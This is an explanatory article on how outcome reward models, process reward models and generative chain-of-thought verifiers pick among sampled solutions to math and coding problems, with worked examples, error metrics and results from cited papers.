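# Outcome reward models and generative verifiers: why scoring a reasoning solution in one pass is fragile

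## How a verifier chooses among sampled solutions

In research on language models, a verifier is a model or program that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Verifiers matter most for problems with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics and programming, because a language model can easily write a hundred attempts at such a problem, and one must then be chosen. An outcome reward model is a verifier that reads a finished solution once and returns a number. A generative verifier is a language model that gives its verdict as text, often after writing out a check of the solution. With either type, a model called the generator writes several candidate solutions, the verifier scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

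Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced trained verifiers for choosing among sampled solutions in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The OpenAI team fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on grade-school word problems, drew 100 solutions to each test problem, and returned the one that a second fine-tuned model scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. In related work, other researchers had already ranked a model's story continuations by human preference, and a group led by Shen was training a single model to both write and rank solutions to word problems at about the same time.

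### Where the different solutions come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so it writes the same solution every time. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the lower-scoring one 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at 0.5. One such pick early in a solution, such as "per week" where another run has "per day", can change the rest of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues set the temperature to 0 when a model had one attempt at a problem and to 0.7 when it had a hundred.

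The candidates differ in their reasoning as well as their answers, because the generator writes out its working before giving a result. This practice, known as chain of thought, improves accuracy and lets the verifier read the reasoning behind each answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, the share of problems it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

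### Votes, scores and the oracle

Best-of-N samples N candidate solutions and returns the one with the highest verifier score. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would not change the choice. Developers also use the same scorers as rewards when training a generator. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can be a worse training signal than a less accurate one.

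Self-consistency uses no verifier and ignores the reasoning, returning the most common final answer among the sampled solutions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoning that different valid solutions reach the same answer, while flawed ones rarely agree. With 40 samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method requires answers that can be checked for agreement, so it can't be applied directly to essays.

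Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that solution. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than a plain count of votes. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, which is a good reason to use a separate verifier.

The oracle is an imaginary selector that picks a correct solution whenever the samples contain one. Its accuracy is the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and no method that must return one of the samples can beat it. Researchers also call this share coverage, or pass@k for k samples. They usually estimate it by drawing a larger pool of N solutions, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random k of them include at least one:

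pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct solution in a pool of five, a random three contain it 60% of the time.

Real selectors can fall far short of the oracle, getting many problems wrong even when the samples include a correct solution. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled solutions to 128 competition-style problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct on 82.9% of the problems. They tested three selection methods: majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model trained on preference ratings rather than correctness labels, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. The method that gained most from further sampling chose a correct answer on 40.5% of the problems.

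### Five solutions to one problem

Cobbe and colleagues include a problem about a kennel with 3 German Shepherds and 2 Bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a Bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? They eat 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 21 kilograms a day, so they need 7 × 21 = 147 kilograms a week.

OpenAI's models produced the answers 147, 56 and 49 to this problem. The answer 21, the repeat of 56 and all the scores below are invented for illustration.

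| Sample | Working | Answer | Good verifier | Bad verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 | 56 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 | 56 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 | 147 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 5 × 7 + 2 × 7 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Self-consistency returns 56, which gets two votes while every other answer gets one. Both samples that reach 56 leave out the fact that the kennel has more than one dog of each breed, and a mistake that a model is prone to will recur across samples. Best-of-5 returns 147 with the good verifier and 21 with the bad one. The solution that gives 21 has correct arithmetic but omits the last step. The oracle counts the problem as solved because 147 is in the pool.

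A system can also combine voting and scoring, either by weighting each sample's vote by its verifier score or by letting only the few top-scored samples vote. Cobbe and colleagues found that the second method worked best when they had 100 solutions to choose from.

### Counting a verifier's errors

One problem isn't enough to judge a verifier, so researchers test it on many solutions whose correctness they already know. To count its errors, they need a yes-or-no verdict on each solution. A generative verifier may give one directly. If a verifier gives a numerical score instead, researchers pick a cutoff and count every solution that scores above it as accepted. Here is a hypothetical verifier's record on 100 solutions, 40 of which are correct.

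| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, here 12 false positives out of 60 wrong solutions, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 36 of 48, or 75%.

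Papers differ in which of these they report. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the true-negative rate, which is one minus the false-positive rate and would be 80% in the table. It also gives the verification gain, which is the increase in the share of correct solutions after removing those the verifier rejects. In the table, that share rises from 40% to 75%. Brown and colleagues use "precision" more loosely, for how often a method identifies the correct samples in a collection.

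Precision depends on the generator and the problems as well as on the verifier. If π is the share of solutions that are correct, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If the same verifier keeps both of its rates on harder problems, where only 10 solutions in 100 are correct, it accepts 9 correct solutions and 18 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 33%. Plain accuracy is a poor measure on such a set because a verifier that rejected every solution would score 90%. Zhou and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which would give that verifier 50%.

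A verifier's yes-or-no accuracy, even when measured fairly, does not determine how well it will do at best-of-N. In the kennel example, with a cutoff of 0.5, the good verifier accepts four of the five solutions, three of them wrong, so it judges only two of five correctly. The bad verifier judges four of five correctly, but its one error is to give the highest score to the solution that answers 21, so it returns the wrong answer. The good verifier makes more errors, but it gives the right solution the highest score, so it returns the right answer.

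*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction, reports both measures and notes that they are correlated. The kennel, which was built to make them disagree, is therefore an extreme case. But even with correlated measures, a verifier can do better on one and worse on the other.

Pairwise accuracy comes closer to measuring what best-of-N needs, but it still overstates how well a verifier selects solutions. The bad verifier scores the correct solution, 147, above three of the four wrong ones, so its pairwise accuracy is 75%, yet it fails the problem because it ranks the fourth wrong solution first. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score human preferences rather than mathematical correctness, reports best-of-N accuracy alongside pairwise accuracy because one misplaced response fails the whole item. If a verifier ordered 90% of pairs of correct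 and wrong solutions correctly, and the comparisons were independent, it would rank one correct solution above four wrong ones about 66% of the time. In practice the figure would be somewhat higher, since all four comparisons share the correct solution's score.

### What counts as correct

All of these measures depend on a way to decide which solutions are correct. Nearly all the mathematical work counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches a reference answer. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their verifier's training data this way. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the same rule in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to grade the solutions their reward models selected, even though they had paid people to label individual steps for training.

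The rule is appealing because a computer can apply it to millions of solutions. Matching answers can be a little tricky, because the same answer can be written in different ways. *Trust but Verify!*, a survey of verifier design (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes". To avoid marking right answers wrong, Zhou and colleagues used a program that compares mathematical expressions and added a language model as a second check.

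The rule's larger weakness is that it does not check the reasoning. A solution that reaches the right number through invalid steps, such as a lucky guess or two errors that cancel, still counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues call these solutions "false positives", but in the table above a false positive is a solution with a wrong final answer that the verifier accepts. "Right answer with invalid reasoning" is a clumsier term, but it avoids the confusion. Such solutions can also make a careful verifier look worse, because final-answer grading counts rejecting them as a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues show an example in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution with a correct answer and a faulty explanation.

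How often a solution reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning depends on the generator and the problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the reference answer to a grade-school problem. The reasoning was valid in 96 and invalid in 6. The other 3 all belonged to one problem whose reference answer was wrong. This result is reassuring for easy word problems, where it is hard to reach the right number by chance, but it is weaker evidence about harder ones. Lightman and colleagues thought that invalid reasoning behind right answers was, if anything, over-represented in the competition problems they used.

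This research often uses three sets of problems. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH500 is a random sample of 500 competition-style problems from the larger MATH collection. AIME is an American high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Frontier models now solve most of the problems in GSM8K and MATH500, so a verifier's results on those two sets mostly show how it handles errors made by older or smaller generators.

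## What a single score can and cannot capture

An outcome reward model (ORM) is usually a language model retrained to output a number instead of the next word. Zhang and colleagues built a standard ORM as a baseline for their own verifiers by training Google's small open Gemma models on correctness labels.

### From a solution to a number

The ORM takes in the problem and the whole candidate solution as one string of tokens. It processes them in a single forward pass, which means that each of its layers runs once. Instead of picking a next token at the end of the text, the ORM takes the score z of one reserved token and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

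r = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of 6.9 gives 0.999. The model produces this score without writing any text.

For training data, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 grade-school problems from GSM8K. They kept at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions per problem and balanced the two kinds overall. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss:

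L = −E[log r(x, y⁺)] − E[log(1 − r(x, y⁻))]

Here x is a problem, y⁺ a correct solution, y⁻ a wrong one, and E an average over the training set. The penalty for a wrong solution grows steeply as its score approaches 1. A wrong solution adds about 0.1 to the loss if it scores 0.1, about 0.7 if it scores 0.5, and about 6.9 if it scores 0.999.

This loss is lowest when each score equals the probability that the solution is correct, given the information the model can extract from the text. That probability assumes the training mix, where half the solutions are correct. Like precision, the probability at a given score falls when correct solutions are rarer. If only one in ten is correct and nothing else changes, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 31%. The order of the scores stays the same, so best-of-N still selects the same solution.

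An ORM of this kind can be useful well beyond the problems it was trained on. On high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using the grade-school ORM to choose answers raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy from 52.2% to 74.8%. On college mathematics, accuracy rose less, from 47.6% to 53%.

### Training on pairs instead

Developers can also train a scorer on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one better than the other. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, did this for computer programs. Their model gives each program c for a problem q a score r(q, c), which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one program is better than the other:

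P(c⁺ is better than c⁻) = σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

L = −E[log σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻))]

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 produce the same loss as 103 and 101. As a result, no natural cutoff separates correct programs from incorrect ones, and scores from different problems aren't comparable. Ranking candidates by score also puts one of them first even when all of them are wrong.

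Training on pairs of solutions has an advantage for best-of-N. An ORM trained with cross-entropy can reduce its loss by recognising that a problem is hard and lowering its score for every solution to it, which doesn't help choose between them. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out.

Many pairwise models learn from human preferences, but the loss also works with other kinds of pairs. In CodeScaler's training pairs, the better program had passed every test for its problem and the worse one had failed at least one, so the pairs record correctness. However, CodeScaler started from a general-purpose reward model that had already learned from preference data.

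A pairwise model reads a whole solution once and returns one number, so in that sense it is an outcome reward model too. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a classifier trained on correctness labels. Readers therefore can't rely on the name alone to know what a model's scores mean.

### Three wrong solutions with high scores

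Zhang and colleagues show several solutions that their ORM misjudged. In one problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking both. The solution prices the pair at $10 × 80% = $8, adds Netflix to get $18, and concludes that Tim saves $42. The word "each" means that the pair costs $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34. Apart from the misread price, the solution's arithmetic is correct, and the ORM gave it a score of 0.999.

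In another problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her time spent editing. The solution correctly finds a total of 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours, but then divides minutes by hours, writing (90 / 7.5) × 100 = 12%. That equation is also false, because its left side equals 1,200. The correct answer is (1.5 / 7.5) × 100 = 20%. The ORM scored this solution 0.8414.

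The last of the three comes from the harder MATH collection, though the ORM had trained only on grade-school problems. The problem describes a line by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t and asks for the slope and intercept. The solution correctly substitutes t = (x − 8)/2 to get y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2, then simplifies this in one step to (3/2)x − 23/2. The ORM gave the solution a score of 0.827, but the intercept is wrong. The constants are −1 and −12, so it should be −13. Checking the point at t = 0 would have exposed the mistake, because the line passes through (8, −1) but the solution's equation gives y = 0.5 at x = 8.

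Zhang and colleagues' proposed chain-of-thought verifier gave the three solutions 0.0015, 0.25 and 0.44. These examples can't show how often an ORM fails, because the researchers chose them to illustrate its failures. They print 15 scored solutions, 12 wrong and 3 correct, and with a cutoff of 0.5 the ORM misjudged every one. The correct solutions scored 0.04, 0.17 and 0.25. One wrong solution, which scored 0.98, gives Jim's age as 44 in a problem where John is 28 and used to be twice Jim's age.

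### The case for fragility

Examples like these suggest that there is something fragile about scoring a solution in one pass. The argument has four premises:

- The training label covers the whole solution, so it doesn't show where an error is.
- A single pass carries out a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the solution is.
- The score comes without reasons.
- Surface features, such as length, can predict correctness in the training data, so a model may come to depend on them instead of on the reasoning.

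Only the premise about surface features needs experimental evidence. The others follow from how an ORM works, but how much they matter is still a question.

### One label for a whole solution

In the song problem, the first two steps are right and the last is wrong, but the training label would simply be "wrong". The ORM would have to learn from many other solutions that the error came from mixing minutes with hours and not from adding up the total.

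A process reward model, or PRM, is a verifier that scores each step of a solution and combines the step scores into one. Its training data has a label for each step, so the labels for the song solution would be 1, 1 and 0. Lee and colleagues give the usual loss for one solution:

L = −(1/T′) Σ [z(t) log r(t) + (1 − z(t)) log(1 − r(t))], summed from t = 1 to T′

Here r(t) is the score after the first t steps, z(t) is the label of step t, and T′ is the first wrong step, or the last step if every step is correct. Training leaves out the steps after the first error because they are commonly assumed to be wrong too. Lee and colleagues score a new solution by its lowest step score, so a solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.2.

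PRMs do not outperform ORMs in every comparison, which suggests that the inability to locate errors is not the main weakness of ORMs. Lee and colleagues trained both types from the same small open models. The PRM did better in mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, but the two were about equal across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions.

Locating errors may still be useful despite this second comparison, because the step labels came from another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and some were wrong. The researchers also blame longer solutions, in which errors in the step scores compound. Step labels seem to help when they are accurate, but accurate ones are hard to obtain. The single label is easier to collect, and it records whether the final answer is right, which is what matters in best-of-N.

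### A fixed number of operations in sequence

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. A longer solution requires more computation in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same. The model therefore performs no more steps in sequence, each using the result of the one before, for a solution of 5,000 tokens than for one of 50.

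Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. If the numbers inside the transformer have a length in bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, a single pass can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve when the size of the circuits grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least some set number of its inputs are 1. Complexity theorists doubt that TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If it doesn't, a single pass can't solve systems of linear equations exactly for all large inputs.

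An easier problem to picture is finding the final order of five coloured cups in a row after a long list of shuffles. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the mathematical version of this problem, combining a list of permutations of five elements. It shows that, under another standard conjecture, a transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for lists of any length only by writing out intermediate results. If the model writes down the order after each shuffle, it only has to work out the effect of one shuffle at a time.

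Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured how much the writing adds. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens that the model writes before answering. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

TIME(s) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about s steps. CoT(s) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve after writing about s tokens. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in s steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about s tokens.

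| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory of about log n |
| About n | Any problem that a finite-state machine can solve, such as the cups, but nothing that needs memory beyond about n |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

An ORM belongs in the top row and a chain-of-thought verifier lower down. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their 2022 limit does not cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output. The limit has held up for single passes. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without written reasoning place them inside TC⁰.

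These theorems provide limited evidence about real verifiers. The limit on a single pass applies only to solving sufficiently large inputs exactly, so a model may still handle every input of practical size. The results in favour of writing out reasoning assume a slightly modified transformer, and they prove only that suitable weights exist, which training may not find.

A more basic objection is that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. In a graph, which is a set of points joined by links, finding a route between two distant points may take a long search. But if someone has written the route down, a verifier only needs to look up whether each link exists, and it can look them all up at once. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves that a transformer of constant depth is enough for this check.

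In the cups problem, too, if a solution gives the order after every shuffle, a verifier can check line 17 against line 16 without first checking line 15. If the solution gives only the final order, the verifier has to do all the shuffles itself. The limit on a single pass therefore matters mainly where one step of a solution leaves out a long calculation, as in "trying all the cases, we find that 312 of them work".

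None of the three wrong solutions above has a step like that. The streaming solution misses one word, the song solution has errors in a division and a multiplication, and the line solution adds two constants incorrectly. Detecting errors this small shouldn't take a long chain of operations, so the theory doesn't explain why the ORM missed them. More likely, it never learned in training to make these checks.

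### A score without reasons

A score of 0.999 for the streaming solution doesn't show whether the ORM failed to account for the word "each" or made some other mistake. The lack of an explanation makes the ORM's mistakes hard to find and fix, but it doesn't cause them, since a verifier could in principle rank every solution correctly without giving reasons.

Written reasons can also be wrong. In the song problem, the chain-of-thought verifier built by Zhang and colleagues marked the second step as incorrect for not converting 90 minutes into hours, although the step had used 1.5 hours. The verifier's "corrected" version reached the same total of 7.5. In a problem about scoops of ice cream, it counted six scoops and then answered four. It was right to reject both solutions, but its explanations would have misled anyone relying on them.

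### Surface features

Training lowers the loss by using any feature that separates good solutions from bad ones, even if it is unrelated to the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened with the song, since 12% sounds like a reasonable answer, but they did not test this.

Zhu and colleagues looked for such features more systematically in CodeScaler's mistakes. They took programs that Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, had written during training, eight per problem, and ran each one against the problem's tests. CodeScaler did well overall, scoring a random correct program above a random wrong one 87.9% of the time. Its top choice in a group of eight was correct 79.8% of the time.

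They then collected 347 false positives, defined as cases where the highest-scoring program in a group failed its tests. The code in these cases was 28% longer than code CodeScaler had correctly accepted. It also had 37% more algorithmic keywords, and the accompanying reasoning was 38% longer. In another 166 cases, the lowest-scoring program in the group was correct. These responses were about half as long as the wrong ones CodeScaler had correctly ranked last.

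In one programming problem, the task is to find the fewest swaps of neighbouring balls that will move all the black ones to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong one of 661 characters, which moves the black balls to the left, scored 7.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores imply a 3% chance that the correct program is the better one.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly uses length and keywords as signs of quality. That may be true, but they describe no control for problem difficulty. Hard problems tend to need longer programs, and models fail them more often, so even a verifier that ignored length could have longer code among its false positives. Difficulty could also explain why the correct programs ranked last are short, because a correct program is more likely to rank last in its group when the problem is easy and most of the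 other solutions are also correct. A better test would compare solutions to the same problem, or add harmless extra lines to a program and see whether its score rises.

It is also unclear where a preference for length would have come from. CodeScaler could have learned it from its training pairs only if the longer programs passed their tests more often than the shorter ones, and the researchers don't report whether they did. The preference might instead have come from the general-purpose reward model they started with.

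Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives firmer evidence that a scorer can rely too little on the problem. In an ordinary training pair, both programs attempt the same problem, so the model can often rank them from the code alone. The researchers added pairs in which the worse program was written for a different problem, then tested the model on a mixture of matching and mismatched code. It ranked a good program above a bad one 91.1% of the time without the added pairs, and 99.0% of the time when they made up 30% of the training data. Better training data therefore removed most of the weakness, and the model still scored each program in a single pass.

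### Four separate differences

Papers often divide verifiers into "discriminative" ones, which return a number, and "generative" ones, which return text. That division conflates four differences: whether the output is a number or a word, whether the verifier writes out its reasoning, whether it checks each solution once or many times, and what kind of label it learned from.

| Verifier | Output | Written reasoning | Checks per solution | Training label |
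|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM trained on correctness | Number | No | 1 | Whether the final answer is right |
| Yes/No verifier | Probability of "Yes" | No | 1 | Whether the final answer is right |
| Chain-of-thought verifier | Probability of "Yes" | Yes | 32, averaged | Written checks whose verdicts match the final-answer labels |
| CodeScaler | Number | No | 1 | Which of two programs passed all its tests |
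| PRM | Number for each step | No | 1 | Whether each step is right |

Zhang and colleagues built the ORM, the Yes/No verifier and the chain-of-thought verifier in this table. The Yes/No verifier reads a solution and answers the question "Is the answer correct?" straight away. Its score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes".

Changing the output from a number to a word makes little difference by itself. If z(Yes) and z(No) are the scores that the model gives to the two words, then

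p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) = σ(z(Yes) − z(No))

The right-hand side is a number passed through a sigmoid, just as in an ORM. Zhang and colleagues found that their Yes/No verifier did about as well as the ORM or slightly better. They had also trained it to write correct solutions, which improved its verification, so any advantage may not come from the change of output.

Writing out the reasoning is a bigger change, because it lets the verifier carry out more operations in sequence. It also makes repeated checks useful, because a chain-of-thought verifier can generate a different check each time and average the results, whereas an ORM always gives the same solution the same score.

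At least in theory, making a check longer can help where adding more short checks does not. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers a problem about which points in a graph are connected, which one sufficiently long chain of thought can solve. Under a standard conjecture, a majority vote over many chains of a fixed short length is barely more accurate than a coin toss on large graphs, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the graph's size.

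The training label can vary independently of the other three. CodeScaler and the correctness-trained ORM both return a number after one pass, but CodeScaler's number is meaningful only when compared with another program's score on the same problem. The ORM and the Yes/No verifier learned from the same kind of label but differ in their output.

The ORM and the chain-of-thought verifier differ in output, reasoning, number of checks and training text, so comparing them does not isolate what the reasoning contributes. A better comparison is between the Yes/No verifier and a chain-of-thought verifier that writes only one check.

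## What writing out a check adds

Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier can answer immediately, write one check and then answer, or write many checks and average the results. Comparing the three shows how much of its advantage over an ORM comes from the written reasoning.

### Three ways to score with a word

For a problem x, a solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", the score of the Yes/No verifier is

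r = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The vertical bar means "given". A probability is more useful than a "Yes" or "No" alone because best-of-N has to rank the solutions. Two solutions may both get a "Yes", one with probability 0.97 and the other with 0.61.

The chain-of-thought verifier first reads a different instruction, J, which is "Let's verify step by step." It then writes a check v, one sampled token at a time, and only afterwards reaches the question I:

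r = p(Yes | x, y, J, v, I), with v sampled from p(· | x, y, J)

The verdict now depends on the check as well as on the solution. Since the check is a random sample, the verifier can also write K checks and average their scores:

r = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, J, v(i), I), summed from i = 1 to K

Suppose three checks of a wrong solution give probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.06 that it is correct. A verifier that wrote only the first check would accept the solution with near certainty, but the average is 0.35. Zhang and colleagues call this procedure majority voting, though it averages probabilities rather than counting votes. They use 32 checks per solution in most of their experiments.

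The printed scores suggest how divided the checks can be. A model that has just written out its reasoning usually puts nearly all its probability on one final word, so each check contributes a number close to 0 or 1. The solution with the wrong intercept scored 0.438, close to 14/32 (0.4375), so about 14 of the 32 checks probably accepted it. The song solution scored 0.2498, close to 8/32 (0.25), so about 8 checks probably accepted it. The streaming solution scored 0.0015, so probably almost none did.

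If 44% of a verifier's checks accept a solution, the score from one check has a standard deviation of about 0.5, nearly the same as a coin toss. Averaging 32 independent checks reduces this to about 0.09, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the checks share.

### Making the training checks

A verifier needs examples of checks to learn to write them. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues generated them with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the same model that had written the solutions.

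The obvious way to collect checks is to ask a model to check a solution and keep the check if its verdict matches the known label. But a verdict has only two possible values, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. If a model checks 100 wrong solutions, finds the real error in 40 and guesses on the other 60, it will guess "No" on about 30 of those. Filtering this way keeps about 70 checks, and about 30 of them (43%) reject the solution without finding the error.

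Zhang and colleagues improved the checks by also giving Gemini a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer. Gemini could then find where the two solutions diverged. They still filtered the checks by verdict afterwards. If the reference raised the number of errors found from 40 to 90 in the example above, the filter would keep 95 checks, and only 5 of them would be unfounded.

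The verifier never sees the reference solution, in training or in use. It learns to predict each token of the check, and then "Yes" or "No", from the problem and the candidate solution alone. Once trained, it copies a step of the solution, writes an "expected answer" for that step, and marks the step right or wrong. In the line problem, redoing the simplification this way exposed the wrong intercept. Training on such text also shows the verifier where errors are, which a single label can't do.

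In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, verifiers did significantly better when their training checks were written using a reference solution. Training on several checks of each solution also worked better than training on one. The researchers suspect that the variety keeps the verifier from learning the errors in any single check.

They also trained the verifier to solve problems itself, by adding a second term to the loss:

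L = L(checks) + λ L(correct solutions)

Each L on the right is the usual next-token prediction loss, and λ sets the weight of the solutions. Training on a moderate share of solutions improved verification on every task, with or without written checks, but too large a share made it worse.

Even with these refinements, the filter uses only the verdict, so a check with faulty reasoning can still get through. Lee and colleagues, who used the same kind of filter without reference solutions, give an example from their training data. The question is whether a shopper who sees a display case about to fall on a stranger has a legal duty to act. The solution correctly answers that she has none, but one of its reasons is the false claim that Good Samaritan laws protect people who fail to help. The check includes the correct fact that these laws protect people who do help, yet it still approves the solution's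 reason. It went into the training set because its final "Yes" matched the label.

### The results from 2024

In Zhang and colleagues' best-known result, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems with one attempt at each. The share rose to 93.4% when Gemini made several attempts at each problem and a Gemma 2 verifier with 9 billion parameters chose one after writing 32 checks of each attempt.

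That gain of 20 points combines the benefit of having many attempts with the benefit of writing checks. Even a mediocre selector can improve on a single attempt, so the fairer baseline is an ORM choosing among the same solutions. The researchers give both baselines for four mathematics subjects from MMLU, using verifiers that had trained only on grade-school problems:

| MMLU subject | One attempt | ORM | Written checks | Gain over the ORM |
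|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 points |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 3.1 points |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 points |

On high-school mathematics, the ORM alone accounted for 22.6 of the 23.9 points gained over a single attempt. Written checks made a larger difference on the two hardest subjects. In college mathematics, they accounted for 3.1 of the 8.5 points gained, more than a third.

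The verifier also did well on MATH500, again after training only on grade-school problems. Best-of-32 with written checks solved 44.6% of the problems, compared with 28% for a single attempt. The verifier matched the ORM's best-of-32 accuracy with only 5 solutions, 6.4 times fewer.

This ratio looks more impressive than the differences in the table, partly because accuracy rises slowly as N grows, so a verifier that is a few points better can match a weaker one with a small fraction of the samples. The ratio also counts only solutions, not the computation used to check them. Checking 5 solutions 32 times each takes 160 written checks, whereas the ORM scores 32 solutions in 32 short passes, so needing fewer solutions may not reduce total computation.

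The chain-of-thought verifier's advantage was smaller when Zhang and colleagues used the scores to weight a vote. The ORM then needed 2.5 times as many solutions to reach the same accuracy. Voting probably offsets some of the ORM's mistakes, because several solutions that agree on a different answer can outvote one overrated solution.

The largest gains came on two artificial tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of a list of words. A program wrote the training checks for these tasks, so they contained no errors. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for lists of five or six. Average accuracy rose from 5% for a single attempt to 45.3%. This was close to the oracle's accuracy, so on most of the remaining problems the generator had not produced a correct solution to choose. These tasks show how well the method can work when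 the training checks are flawless and every problem calls for the same short procedure, but few real problems meet either condition.

### Where the gain comes from

The Yes/No verifier was at best slightly better than the ORM, but adding written checks improved it substantially. Most of the gain over the ORM therefore comes from the written reasoning.

Some of the improvement comes from averaging several written checks, which the Yes/No verifier can't do. On college mathematics, a single written check per solution beat the ORM's 53.0%, so writing has some value without averaging. On GSM8K, averaging two sampled checks beat one check written at a temperature of zero, and adding more checks brought further gains. Writing and averaging both seem to help, at least for these small models.

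Writing out a check was not enough by itself, though. Zhang and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to act as the verifier without any special training. It wrote 32 checks of each solution and took a majority vote, but did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers, even though Gemini was the more capable model. This is probably because Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote the checks used to train the Gemma models, but none when it served as the verifier.

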